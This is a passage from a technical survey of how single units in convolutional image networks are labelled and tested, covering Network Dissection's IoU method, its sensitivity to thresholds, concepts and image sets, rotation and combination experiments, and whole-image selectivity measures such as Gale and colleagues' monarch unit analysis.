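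Researchers who reuse the method don't all enlarge the maps in the same way. The *Net2Vec* (2018) program applies the threshold to the small map before enlarging it, so a single value above the threshold fills a whole square in the result. CSAILVision's *NetDissect Lite*, a faster version of the original code, uses a different enlargement function and, according to its documentation, can give slightly different results. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, an extended version of the original paper, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) add that a unit may not be centred in its receptive field, which can shift the enlarged map by a few pixels.

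A more serious limitation is that an active position does not show what made the unit active. Each map value is assigned to the centre of the receptive field, but anything in the field can contribute to it, and the effective field of a conv5 unit is about 70 pixels wide. A unit that depends on the edge of the road below a bus could therefore be active on the bus. Overlap with an object's mask is good evidence that the unit is not responding to something far from the object, such as the sky above a lamp, but much weaker evidence that it is not responding to something that touches the object or forms part of it.

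Zhou and colleagues also varied the activation threshold, from the top 0.25% of values to the top 4%. Below 0.5%, they found fewer objects. With looser thresholds, more units matched colours, textures and large regions. Two units that matched "painting" and "horse" at 0.5% both matched "brown" when the threshold was loose. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a tight threshold reveals the specific concept a unit is sensitive to, while a loose one reveals its general preferences.

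This may be so, but the change partly follows from the formula. When 0.5% of the pixels are active, a colour that covers 9% can score at most 0.055, while an object that covers 0.5% can score up to 1. When 4% are active, the colour can reach 0.44 and the object only 0.125. Even a random scatter of active pixels would then score nearly 0.03 for the colour. Loosening the threshold therefore shifts the advantage from small concepts to large ones, regardless of what the unit responds to. "Brown" may well describe the weaker responses of both units, but its higher score at the loose threshold is not strong evidence that it does.

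Some researchers also change which images they include. *Towards Semantic Interpretation of Thoracic Disease and COVID-19 Diagnosis Models* (2021) applies the method to chest X-rays and counts pixels only in images that contain the concept, so activity on other images doesn't lower the unit's IoU. This would hardly matter in the lamp example, where removing all 28 misplaced pixels would raise the IoU only from 0.042 to 0.044. It matters much more for a small concept. If 50 pixels are active, 50 have the label and 8 are both, the IoU is 8/92, or 0.087. If the 42 misplaced pixels are all in images without the concept, leaving those images out raises the IoU to 8/50, or 0.16.

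### The choice of concepts and images

Network Dissection can only label a unit with a concept from its dataset, Broden. Zhou and colleagues mention "the corner of a room" as something a unit might detect that Broden lacks. They also point out that a unit for the legs of wooden stools would score poorly on "chair" and might get no label. The gaps are most obvious in the early layers. In a Places-trained AlexNet, people accepted 71% of the method's labels in conv5 but only 37% in the first layer, where Broden's colours and textures were often not specific enough. They accepted 91% and 82%, respectively, of the labels that other people had written. These figures cover only units whose top images had a theme that people could agree on.

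If the concept list lacks the right word, a unit can also get a wrong label instead of no label. In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) describe a unit that matched "trade name" and similar concepts because the list had no word for a shop window. When they added the missing words, the unit's label included them and its IoU rose.

The images affect a unit's label as much as the words do. Ramaswamy and colleagues labelled the units of a ResNet-18, an 18-layer network trained on Places365, first using only the ADE images and then only the Pascal images. Of the 123 units that passed the 0.04 cut-off both times, they report very different labels for 60 in the main text and 69 in the appendix.

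| Unit | Label from ADE (IoU) | Label from Pascal (IoU) |
|---|---|---|
| 454 | car (0.218) | car (0.156) |
| 318 | computer (0.079) | TV (0.251) |
| 257 | tent (0.042) | bus (0.279) |
| 239 | pool table (0.069) | horse (0.171) |
| 446 | pool table (0.193) | TV (0.086) |

Unit 257's IoU for "bus" is nearly as high as those of the best units on the project page, so someone who had seen only the Pascal result would probably have called it an excellent bus detector.

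These may be polysemantic units, which respond to several unrelated things, with each collection revealing a different one. Ramaswamy and colleagues reject this explanation because only 7 of the 69 units had an IoU above 0.04 for both of their labels. But a concept has to cover at least 0.02% of the pixels for any unit to pass that threshold, and some concepts are much rarer in one collection than in the other. Dogs, for example, appear in 12.0% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE images. A unit could respond equally to pool tables and horses and still fail the test for horses in a collection that has hardly any. The result shows convincingly that a unit's label depends on the images used, but it does not rule out polysemantic units.

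La Rosa and Gilpin took a network trained to tell bird species apart and tested it on ADE images. Some of its strongest responses matched "pool table" with an IoU of 0.328 and "car" with 0.22. The first score is higher than any on the project page, yet neither concept has any obvious use for identifying birds. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend testing a network on images similar to those it was trained on.

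Even with more than a thousand concepts, scattered pixels are unlikely to match one by luck, because at the 0.5% threshold the IoU expected by chance never exceeds 0.005. Very rare concepts can't produce lucky matches either, because a concept must cover at least 0.02% of the pixels to match. Among images with object labels, that is about six whole images, so a concept that appears in only ten would have to fill about 60% of each.

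The main difficulty is that the method labels each unit with only its highest-scoring concept, even if related concepts score nearly as well. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (2023) lists all the scores for one unit of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365. Its high-scoring concepts include "nursery", "cradle" and "attic", which do not look much alike. Zhou and colleagues show a GoogLeNet unit that responds to both jets and white ellipsoids, so "airplane" may be only the closest available word for what it detects.

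Because a pixel can have several labels, the label with the highest score may also depend on how many pixels each concept covers. For example, a unit might have 50 active pixels, all on the heads of cats. If 100 pixels show cats and 400 show the heads of people and animals, the unit scores 0.50 for "cat" and 0.125 for "head", so it is labeled "cat" even though it responds only to their heads.

Concepts that appear together can also be hard to tell apart. For whole-image labels such as "bedroom", the mask covers the bed, the lamp and the wall, so a unit that responds only to pillows can match the label. Pixel masks usually separate a bed from the lamp beside it, but they are less useful for overlapping objects, such as a pillow on a bed, particularly when the activation map is coarse.

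### Masks from a segmentation network

With human-drawn masks, the method works only on the few image collections that have them. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) removed this restriction by using another neural network, trained on the outlines in ADE, which could mark concepts in any photograph. Bau, Zhu and colleagues explain on the study's web page, *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Network* (2020), that a network can therefore be tested on the images used to train it. The paper's scores come from the collection used to train the classifier, Places365, but from its 36,500 validation images, which the classifier had not seen in training. Using the same collection largely solves the problem of testing a scene network on unfamiliar kinds of picture.

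The revision also raised the share of activations above the threshold from 0.5% to 1% and left the IoU cut-off at 0.04. The settings file *dissect_all.sh* has the same two values. Doubling the active share changes the test considerably. The lamp unit in the earlier example would now have 100 active pixels, and only 24 of them would have to be on lamps, a precision of 24% instead of 44%. Its highest possible IoU would rise from 0.10 to 0.20. For a concept that covers only 0.1% of the pixels, the highest possible IoU would fall from 0.20 to 0.10, and the recall needed to reach the cut-off would rise from 23% to 42%.

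The list of concepts also changed. The 2020 list has 1,825 entries, nearly all of them objects and parts, with some materials and colours. Most of the parts are the top, bottom, left or right half of an object. The 2020 study no longer scores units against scenes or textures, so a unit that would have matched "chequered" in 2017 must match another concept or none. Counts of matching units from the two studies are therefore not directly comparable, even for the same network.

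Bau and colleagues present unit 150 in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, a 16-layer network trained on Places365, as an airplane detector with an IoU of 0.09. Only five of the 365 scene classes involve aviation. If airplanes filled a fifth of the area of the pictures in those classes and appeared nowhere else, they would cover about 0.27% of all pixels. The IoU would then imply a pixel precision of about 10% and a recall of about 38%. Most of the unit's active area would be outside the airplanes, some of it presumably just beyond their edges.

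The new masks contain errors of their own. Measured against human masks, the segmentation network has a mean IoU of 23.4% for objects, 28.8% for parts and 54.2% for materials. These figures are useful for judging the scores of hidden units, because even a network trained to outline objects is often far from perfect. But a unit's score now measures agreement between two networks. Random errors in the masks will usually lower the score, while errors that both networks share can raise it, for instance if the segmentation network marks any pale shape on a runway as an airplane and the unit responds to such shapes too.

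La Rosa and Gilpin's results suggest that a unit's labels depend on where the masks come from. They matched 512 units of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365 to combinations of up to three concepts, once with human-annotated masks from ADE and once with masks from a segmentation network that accepts any list of words. For the strongest activations, the average IoU was 0.070 with the human-annotated masks and 0.079 with the generated ones, so the generated masks seemed at least as good. Yet the two sets of explanations shared only 56% of their labels.

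Some of the differences are trivial, such as "CD player" and "video player" for the same unit. Others involve things that usually appear in the same picture, such as a traffic light and a road. But 19% of the concepts were mismatches between things that appeared together in at most half of the relevant images, if at all. La Rosa and Gilpin attribute these mainly to patterns that neither list had a word for. When the right word is missing, the wrong label a unit gets can depend on where the masks came from.

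## How many units match a concept, and whether units are special

Bau and colleagues report in a set of slides that 81 of the 256 conv5 units in an AlexNet trained on Places365 match an object, meaning that their IoU with it is above 0.04. These units match only 40 different objects. At least two of them match mountains, with IoUs of 0.13 and 0.11. The 2014 study asked workers to name the top images and counted 141 or 151 object units in a similar network, which is more than half of the layer. The share drops to just under a third when the label has to fit a set of masks.

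The papers on Network Dissection mostly report the number of different concepts that at least one unit in a layer matches, which they call the number of "unique detectors". Six lamp units in a layer add one to this number, the same as a single lamp unit would. The number measures how varied the matches are, not how many units match something or how good the matches are.

### Colours first, objects later

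The most detailed layer-by-layer figures come from Zhou and colleagues, who studied an AlexNet trained on Places205. Three people wrote a short description of each unit after seeing the image patches that activated it most. Zhou and colleagues took the most common description, or the most confident one if all three disagreed, and asked raters whether it was valid. The table counts the units whose descriptions the raters judged valid, grouped by type of description.

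| Layer | Units with a valid description | Colour | Texture | Object | Material, part or scene | Human labels accepted | Network Dissection labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 36 | 19 | 2 | 0 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 45 | 53 | 22 | 6 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 44 | 64 | 109 | 30 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 19 | 72 | 127 | 40 | 82% | 59% |
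| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 12 | 23 | 114 | 45 | 91% | 71% |

Object units make up 2% of the first layer, 28% of the third and 45% of the fifth. The labels from Network Dissection follow the same order, with colours and textures in early layers and objects in late ones. In VGG-16, Bau and colleagues found that the number of different objects rose from 28 in the first of the last three convolutional layers to 51 in the last, while the number of object parts fell from 25 to 22.

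The last two columns of the table show how people judged the labels. Raters saw 15 top images of a unit with the active patches highlighted, and voted on whether a label described most of them. They did not know whether a person or the program had chosen the label. In conv5, human labels scored 20 points higher than program labels overall, with a gap of 15 points for objects (90% against 75%) and 57 points for textures (96% against 39%).

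The comparison favours the human labels, because it includes only units whose human label raters had already accepted once. This leaves out the other 62 units in conv5, where the program's labels might have done better. The ratings also cover only each unit's strongest responses.

Network Dissection's labels don't depend much on which images are in the collection. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They drew 100 random samples from the image collection, each as large as the original and with repeats allowed, and labelled the units again with each sample. Network Dissection gave more stable labels than CLIP-Dissect, a newer method that uses a model of images and text instead of masks. Its labels were also more concrete, while CLIP-Dissect's included "fostering"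 and "bibliographic". Yan and colleagues suggest that information about location explains the difference.

Resampling one collection is a weak test, however. When Ramaswamy and colleagues switched from ADE images to Pascal images, about half of the units they compared got a very different label.

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) also studies ResNet-50, but without masks. It labels each unit by how closely the unit's numerical representation aligns with that of a phrase, then counts the units in each category. For example, three units match "horns". This shows that the units are associated with horns, but not whether they are active on the horns or on the rest of the animal.

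### Architectures

Zhou and colleagues compared the last convolutional layers of five networks. ResNet-152 matched the largest number of distinct concepts, followed by DenseNet-161, VGG-16, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Networks trained on Places matched more concepts than those trained on ImageNet. They concluded that deeper networks seem to be more interpretable, but warned that the count may favour large networks. The last layer of ResNet-152 has 2,048 units, eight times as many as AlexNet's. VGG-16 matched the most concepts per unit. In the 2020 study, the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has 512 units and matched 93 concepts, made up of 51 objects, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours.

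To test the effect of size, Zhou and colleagues tripled the number of units in AlexNet's conv5 to 768. The network matched many more concepts, although its accuracy on Places365 hardly changed. Increasing the number to 1,024 or 2,048 units added few more concepts. So the size of the layer explains part of the differences between networks, but probably not all of them. In the same experiment, they also removed the fully connected layers and calculated the class scores directly from the average activation of each conv5 unit, which may itself have encouraged units to respond to whole objects.

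The size of the activation map matters too. In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi found that the last layer of GoogLeNet, with 7 × 7 maps, marked concepts less accurately than the last layer of VGG-16, with 14 × 14 maps. An earlier GoogLeNet layer, also with 14 × 14 maps, did better than VGG-16. A ranking of networks by their last layers may therefore partly reflect how coarse the maps are.

The number of concepts and the quality of the matches don't always go together. On the project page, Bau and colleagues show two units for each of five objects in three networks trained on Places365:

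| IoU of the two units | House | Dog | Train | Plant | Airplane |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 0.142, 0.087 | 0.216, 0.193 | 0.293, 0.255 | 0.126, 0.092 | 0.172, 0.156 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.137, 0.115 | 0.203, 0.108 | 0.145, 0.143 | 0.139, 0.105 | 0.164, 0.144 |
| VGG-16 | 0.070, 0.070 | 0.205, 0.112 | 0.126, 0.058 | 0.086, 0.068 | 0.150, 0.077 |

VGG-16 matches more different concepts than GoogLeNet, but its better unit scores lower than GoogLeNet's for four of these five objects. Across the objects in ResNet-152, Zhou and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.08) between the number of units for an object and how well those units match it on average, measured by IoU.

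### What the network learns to do

The networks above learned from human labels. Zhou and colleagues also examined 12 self-supervised networks, which learn from tasks whose answers come from the images or videos themselves. One network puts the pieces of a cut-up picture back in order, another predicts the sound that goes with a video frame, and another adds colour to a grey picture. These networks had many texture units but few object units, and all matched far fewer concepts than networks trained on ImageNet or Places.

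The concepts they did match often suited the task. The sound network had some units for people and cars, which make characteristic noises. The colouring network had almost no colour units, which is unsurprising because its input is only grey pictures. A ResNet-18 trained to write captions had many object units, but captions name the objects in a picture, so this training was much closer to training on object labels.

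Self-supervised networks seem to spread information about objects over more units than networks trained on labels do. Fong and Vedaldi found that combining many units improved the match to a concept by a factor of five to six in self-supervised networks, compared with two to four in networks trained on labels. A low count of matching units therefore doesn't mean that a self-supervised network lacks information about objects.

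Zhou and colleagues also varied the training while keeping AlexNet and Places205 the same. Starting from different random weights made little difference to the number of matching units or concepts. Two other changes had more effect:

- Dropout is a technique that switches off randomly chosen units during training so that the network can't rely too much on any one of them. Without it, conv5 had more texture units and fewer object units, and accuracy fell slightly, from 50.0% to 49.2%.
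- Batch normalization rescales each unit's activations during training so that they keep a similar average and spread. It raised accuracy to 50.5% but reduced the number of matching units considerably.

Zhou and colleagues' intuition is that batch normalization makes it easier for training to mix the roles of units. This can't be the full explanation, because ResNet-152 and DenseNet-161 use batch normalization and match more concepts than any of the other networks. The small differences in accuracy show that a network can classify about equally well with many matching units or with few.

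Object and part units start to appear in conv5 after about 10,000 of the 300,000 training steps. Each step uses 256 images, so by then the network has seen each of the 2.4 million training images about once. Some units settle early, such as one that matched "snowy mountain" after 2,446 steps. Others change their label during training. One unit matched "road" before "car", and another matched "road" before "airplane".

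These two units are interesting because cars stand on roads and airplanes on runways. Training may have turned each from a background detector into an object detector. But a unit that responds to a grey surface with something large on it could get either label, depending on where it is most active.

Retraining a finished network on a new task provides stronger evidence about what units respond to. When Zhou and colleagues retrained an ImageNet network on Places365, 139 of the 256 conv5 units kept their label and 117 changed it. They sorted the changes by what the old and new concepts had in common:

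| What the old and new concepts share | Units |
|---|---|
| Similar shape | 47 |
| Similar texture | 31 |
| Similar colour | 18 |
| Similar type of object | 13 |
| No clear similarity | 8 |

A unit for white dogs, for example, became a unit for waterfalls. Of the 117 changes, 96 preserved a shape, texture or colour rather than an object category, which fits the view that many object units respond to visual features typical of an object. Two dog units did become units for horses and cows, as one might expect if units represented object categories as such. The evidence isn't conclusive, since retraining changes the weights, and a unit may have responded to different features before and after.

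### Units against random combinations

At each position in the image, the 256 units of conv5 produce 256 numbers, which are the coordinates of a point in a 256-dimensional space. Each unit is one axis of this space, and any weighted combination of units is a direction. If most directions matched a concept about as well as the units do, labelling units would be pointless, because labels would fit countless other combinations in the same layer equally well.

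Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, concluded that this was the case. For a unit, they looked for the images x with the highest activation. For a direction, they chose random weights *v* and looked for the images with the highest value of

⟨φ(x), *v*⟩ = *v*₁φ₁(x) + *v*₂φ₂(x) + …,

where φ₁(x), φ₂(x) and so on are the activations of the units. They did this for AlexNet and for a network trained on handwritten digits. The images for random combinations seemed to have as much in common as the images for single units. They judged this by eye and only from the top images.

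Bau and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2017 with Network Dissection in place of human judgement. They multiplied the 256 activations at each position by a random orthogonal matrix *Q*, which rotates the space. Each of the 256 new channels is then a mixture of all the old ones, with positive and negative weights typically about 1/16 in size. The rotation loses no information, because multiplying by the transpose *Q*ᵀ restores the original activations. A network that applied *Q*ᵀ after the rotation would therefore classify every image exactly as before.

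The rotated channels matched 80% fewer distinct concepts than the units did. If concepts appeared in most directions, the two numbers should have been about the same. Bau and colleagues also tried partial rotations, and the number fell further the more they rotated the space. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on Places365 and the other on ImageNet, and the number dropped in both.

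They also checked whether a network can learn from rotated activations without being given *Q*ᵀ. They kept the convolutional layers of an AlexNet that was 50.3% accurate on Places365 and trained new fully connected layers on top of them. Accuracy was 51.9% with the original activations and 51.7% with rotated ones, so the later layers evidently don't need the concepts to line up with single units.

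Training could plausibly align concepts with individual units because AlexNet replaces negative values with zero separately in each unit, so the units are not interchangeable with other directions during training.

The two studies disagree largely because they used different tests. Zhou and colleagues describe a random combination of units whose top images looked like a very consistent set of heads, but its IoU over the whole collection was lower than that of a single head unit. Top images can make a unit or combination of units look much more selective than it is, and they were the only evidence Szegedy and colleagues had.

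The rotation experiment is good evidence that units are special compared with random directions. It doesn't show that they are good detectors, because even fairly poor ones would produce a large drop. Suppose the images have 10,000 pixels, of which 50 show dogs, and a unit is active on 50 pixels, 20 of them on dogs. Its precision and recall are both 40%, and its IoU is 20/80, or 0.25. Now mix it equally with other units that respond to other things, so that each supplies an equal share of the mixture's 50 strongest pixels:

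| Units in the mixture | Active pixels on dogs | IoU with "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.042 |
| 6 | 3.3 | 0.034 |

With six units, the mixture falls below the 0.04 cut-off, and a random rotation mixes all 256. The number of matched concepts would therefore fall sharply, even though the original unit missed 60% of the dog pixels and was mostly active on other things.

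The experiment also doesn't show that each class has its own unit. The 81 object units in AlexNet cover 40 objects, so some objects have more than one unit, while most of the 584 objects in Broden have none. A unit could also respond to two unrelated things and still match one of them better than a random mixture of units does.

A random direction is a weak baseline to compare units against, and a carefully chosen direction may do better than any unit. In *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations*, Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas (2023) search, without using labels, for a rotation after which only a few channels are active at each position. They report that the method finds interpretable directions in several well-known convolutional networks.

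In *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025) drop the requirement that the directions be at right angles and learn two for each concept. One shows where the concept is in the image, and the other shows how the network's answer changes when there is more or less of it. People who explain a network through single units usually assume that one axis serves both purposes. When labelled with Network Dissection, the learned directions often scored substantially better than those from two standard methods, principal component analysis and non-negative matrix factorization.

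### Combinations learned for each concept

Fong and Vedaldi tested directly whether a combination represents a concept better than the best single unit. They used the same concepts as Network Dissection and mainly studied an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. For each of the 682 concepts with pixel masks, they trained a set of weights *w* to predict the mask:

M(x) = σ( Σ *w*ₖ · 𝟙[Aₖ(x) > Tₖ] ).

Here Aₖ(x) is the activation of unit *k* at a given position, Tₖ is its 0.5% threshold, and 𝟙 is 1 if Aₖ(x) exceeds Tₖ and 0 otherwise. As before, σ turns the sum into a probability, and a pixel counts as part of the concept if that probability is above one half. Using a single unit is the special case in which all weights but one are zero. They used training images to choose the best unit for each concept, then compared that unit with the combination on other images.

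A second test, covering 1,189 concepts, used each unit's average activation over an image to decide whether the image contained a concept. Half the images contained the concept. The table gives the share of concepts for which the combination did at least as well as the single unit.

| | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking the concept | 91.6% | 86.8% | 84.0% | 82.3% | 75.7% |
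| Classifying images | 87.8% | 90.2% | 85.0% | 87.9% | 88.1% |

These percentages are less impressive than they look, because a single unit is one of the possible combinations, so the combination should lose only through errors in training. Fong and Vedaldi found that it lost mainly on rare or very small concepts. Of the 133 concepts for which it lost in the conv5 classification test, 103 had 20 or fewer training images. The classification test also put single units at a disadvantage, because it used the unit with the largest weight in the combination, which may not be the best unit on its own.

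Fong and Vedaldi measured how many units a concept needs. They selected the units with the largest weights, trained new combinations of only these units, and recorded when adding more stopped improving performance. For marking objects in conv5, performance peaked at about 16 units, compared with eight for parts and materials and 128 for colours. For classifying images, most kinds of concept needed up to 50 units, but scenes needed only about 15. The network thus uses more than one unit to represent an object, but does not spread it evenly over all 256.

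Units were also not exclusive to one concept. One conv5 unit responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows, and marked all three fairly well. In every layer, some units were the best match for many concepts, while a substantial share were the best match for none. With 256 units and 682 concepts, some units must be the best match for more than one concept, but that doesn't require so many others to be the best match for none.

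Network Dissection calculates a single IoU over the whole collection, which doesn't show how the matches are distributed across images. Fong and Vedaldi therefore calculated a separate IoU for each image that contains a dog or a train. The result most relevant to the dispute about detectors is that the best single unit scored zero on many of these images, often because it wasn't active anywhere in the picture.

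The threshold alone doesn't explain this. Based on the figures for ADE and Pascal, dogs appear in about 2% of Broden's images, and a typical unit can be active in a larger share of them. The best dog unit in AlexNet therefore responds strongly to some dogs and misses many others.

Fong and Vedaldi trained and tested the combinations for marking concepts only on images that contain the concept, so a combination for dogs isn't penalized for also marking cats in pictures without dogs. Also, a trained combination shows what information someone could extract from the layer, but not what the network itself uses.

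Still, the single-unit and combination views of a layer are compatible. For about 82% of the concepts in conv5, units that matched the concept better on their own also tended to have larger weights in the combination. A unit that Network Dissection labels "dog" is usually one of the main contributors to the best dog combination. *Making Sense of CNNs* (2020) also takes the evidence to show that units are easier to interpret than random directions, but that a concept involves several units and a unit is involved in several concepts.

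The question remains open for networks in general. *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy* (2025) still investigates whether it is possible to determine if a representation is distributed. Many researchers now look for directions from the start. Some use sparse autoencoders, small additional networks that learn to reconstruct a layer's activations from a few directions at a time, and hope that each direction will have a single meaning. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) examines sparse autoencoders in vision models.

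### Selective units in untrained networks

All of these results come from trained networks, so they can't show whether selective units require training. In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) looked for selective units in untrained AlexNets with random weights. They showed the networks grey pictures of faces, hands, horns, flowers, chairs and scrambled faces, matched for brightness, contrast, size and position. They counted a unit as face-selective if it responded significantly more to faces than to the other pictures (P < 0.001 in a rank-sum test, which compares the order of the responses).

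On average, 250 of the 43,264 units in conv5 were selective for faces. They responded less to scrambled faces than to whole ones, so they weren't just reacting to an eye or a mouth. Baek and colleagues then tested random networks on all 1,000 ImageNet classes and found selective units for 39 of them, including gazanias, a daisy-like flower. Classes with a simple and distinctive appearance had the most selective units.

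The number 43,264 is large because the researchers counted each of the 169 positions in the map of each of the 256 filters as a separate unit. They did so because a filter could be selective at one position and not at another. No particular filter produced most of the face-selective units. A filter that detected faces should respond to a face wherever it appears in the picture, so if a filter and its whole map count as one unit, as in Network Dissection, these results are not evidence that an untrained network has a unit for faces.

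The criterion is also much weaker than a good IoU or high precision. With 200 pictures of each kind, a small but consistent difference in response is statistically significant, even if the responses to faces and chairs overlap almost completely. Random filters respond to differences in shape and shading, and faces differ from chairs in both.

The finding therefore does not explain away the object units in trained networks. But it means that a unit can significantly prefer a class without any learning, at least when the class is visually simple, so such a preference cannot by itself show that training has produced a detector. Studies that test for this preference should compare their results with those from an untrained network of the same design.

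Training doesn't always increase selectivity. When Baek and colleagues trained their networks on ImageNet, which contains many faces but has no class for them, face-selective units were less selective than in the untrained networks. When they added face images to the training set, selectivity rose above the untrained level, although fewer units were face-selective than before training.

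## Testing units as classifiers of whole images

A unit can respond most strongly to faces, or overlap with dogs better than a random direction does, and still respond to thousands of pictures of other things. If it detects a class, its response should exceed some threshold for most pictures of that class and few others. Gale and colleagues looked for such thresholds in AlexNet. They recorded every response of the units they tested, including the weak and zero responses that a collection of top images leaves out.

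### The photographs and the measures

They ran about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs through a trained AlexNet and kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly. For these, they recorded the activations of 233 units in conv5, 2,738 in fc6 and 2,239 in fc7, picked at random because there was no time to analyse every unit. This selection of photographs makes the test easier for the units, because it leaves out those that the network as a whole misclassified.

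Only 233 of the 5,210 units are convolutional, and the paper's main examples come from the fully connected layers. Zhou and colleagues' claims about object detectors were about the last convolutional layer, so the bus units discussed below are more directly relevant to them than the butterfly units.

Let *a*(x) be a unit's activation for image x, and let A be the set of images in one class. The study uses four main measures besides the share of top images that belong to one class.

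- Localist selectivity is a yes-or-no test. A unit passes if its weakest response to the class is stronger than its strongest response to anything else: min *a*(x) for x in A > max *a*(y) for y outside A. This is the grandmother cell in its strictest form.
- Recall at perfect precision turns the same idea into a scale. It is the number of images in A that excite the unit more than every image outside A does, divided by the number of images in A. A localist unit scores 1.
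- Informedness is recall + specificity − 1, where specificity is the share of images outside the class that stay below the threshold. Since specificity is one minus the false-positive rate, informedness is simply recall minus the false-positive rate. Gale and colleagues calculated it for every class at every threshold and kept each unit's highest value.
- The class-conditional mean activation index, or CCMAS, comes from a 2018 study by Morcos and colleagues. If μ_A is the unit's average activation for the class and μ_¬A its average for all other images, the index is (μ_A − μ_¬A) / (μ_A + μ_¬A).

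Informedness doesn't depend on how common the class is. The imaginary bus unit with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% has an informedness of 0.89, whether buses appear in half the images or one in 1,000.

### High scores and low scores for the same units

None of the hidden units was localist. The averages for each layer come from *Selectivity metrics provide misleading estimates of the selectivity of single units* (Gale, Blything and colleagues, 2019), an earlier conference paper on the same activations. Precision in the table is the share of a unit's top 100 images that belong to one class.

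| | conv5 | fc6 | fc7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average recall at perfect precision | below 0.25% | below 0.25% | below 0.25% |
| Average top-100 precision | 9.6% | 12.1% | 15.4% |
| Highest top-100 precision | 77% | 95% | 97% |
| Average CCMAS, best class | 0.49 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Average CCMAS, second-best class | 0.46 | 0.82 | 0.83 |

The last two rows show that a high CCMAS doesn't mean a unit is devoted to one class. Such a unit should score much lower for the runner-up, but the average scores for the top class and the runner-up are nearly the same. For example, unit 0 in fc7 scores 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, but the most common class among the 100 images that activate it most is the orangutan, with 14 images.

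The index is high because most images don't activate a typical fully connected unit at all, so the average for images outside the class is close to zero. A CCMAS of 0.9 means that a unit's average activation for the class is 19 times its average for other images, and 1,487 of the 2,239 units in fc7 exceed 0.9. If a unit doesn't respond to most images, a few dozen strong responses within a class can raise the class average that far. The hidden unit with the highest CCMAS, 0.94, had only 11 images of its class among the 100 images that activated it most.

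Gale and colleagues also constructed artificial data to show how misleading the index can be. A unit that responds to only one image gets the maximum score of 1. A unit that responds strongly to every image, but slightly more strongly to every member of one class, scores only 0.06, although it separates that class perfectly.

Other researchers have found that such choices considerably change the number of units counted as selective. Lado and Dobs (2025), in *Selective Is Selective, or Not?*, looked for face-selective units in a VGG-16 trained to recognise both faces and objects. When they treated each position in an activation map separately, up to 20% of positions were selective by an index that requires responses to faces to be about twice as strong as responses to other things. At most 3% were selective by two significance tests and a measure that accounts for the spread of responses.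 When they summarised each filter's whole map in one number, the measure based on spread instead gave the highest count, up to 35% of filters.

Gale and colleagues found no localist units in AlexNet, whereas Bowers had found them in small recurrent networks. Gale and colleagues suggest that the recurrent networks needed such units because they had to hold several words in memory at once. If each word is a pattern spread over the same units, several patterns blend together and can't be separated. AlexNet doesn't have this problem because it handles one image at a time. In the earlier work, localist units did not appear when the network learned words one at a time, which fits this explanation. However, Gale and colleagues concede that the recurrent networks were also tiny compared with AlexNet, and that the difference in size could also be the reason.

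### The monarch butterfly unit

Gale and colleagues' main example of a unit with misleading top images is unit 1199 in fc6. Monarch butterflies make up 59 of its top 60 images and 95 of its top 100, and its CCMAS is 0.92. It counts as a monarch detector by the 75% precision standard that Zhou and colleagues used. But its average response to all 1,241 monarch images is only 39.2, against a maximum of 95, and its most common response is 0, which occurs for 72 of them. Gale and colleagues note that a person would easily recognise the butterfly in the examples they show of zero, average and maximum responses.

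Their counts make it possible to work out how the unit would do at three thresholds:

| Images counted as detections | Monarchs | Other images | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 59 | 1 | 98% | 4.8% | 0.0001% |
| Top 100 | 95 | 5 | 95% | 7.7% | 0.0007% |
| All with a response above 0 | 1,169 | 120,417 | 1.0% | 94% | 17% |

At the strict thresholds, nearly all the images the unit selects show monarchs, but it misses more than nine monarchs in ten. At the loosest, it selects nearly all the monarchs, along with 120,417 other photographs. Its informedness is highest, at 0.82, at a threshold between the top 100 and zero. The unit's activation is strongly related to monarchs, since a monarch is more than five times as likely as another image to activate it at all. But unless the response is exceptionally strong, it isn't enough on its own to establish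 that a photograph shows a monarch.

Unit 255 in fc7, which also responds most strongly to monarchs, had a recall at perfect precision of 0.08, and no other hidden unit in the study scored higher. This means that between 94 and 97 monarch images activated it more strongly than any image of something else, which is consistent with three of its top 100 images not being monarchs.

### Output units on the same scale

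Gale and colleagues argue that the term "object detector" implies more than a recall of 8%, but a control in the conference paper makes this figure much weaker evidence against the term. They scored AlexNet's output units in the same way, using the units' values before the softmax formula turns them into probabilities. Training assigns each of these units its own class, yet their average recall at perfect precision was only about 5%. One of the best, the goldfinch unit, scored 8.4%.

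The best hidden unit thus does as well on this measure as one of the best output units. If 8% proved that a hidden unit doesn't detect monarchs, it would also prove that the goldfinch unit doesn't detect goldfinches. Nearly all goldfinches excited that unit more than most other photographs did, but its score is low because a few photographs of other things also excited it strongly. If even one non-goldfinch ranks 50th, the recall at perfect precision can't exceed 49 images, however well the unit ranks the rest.

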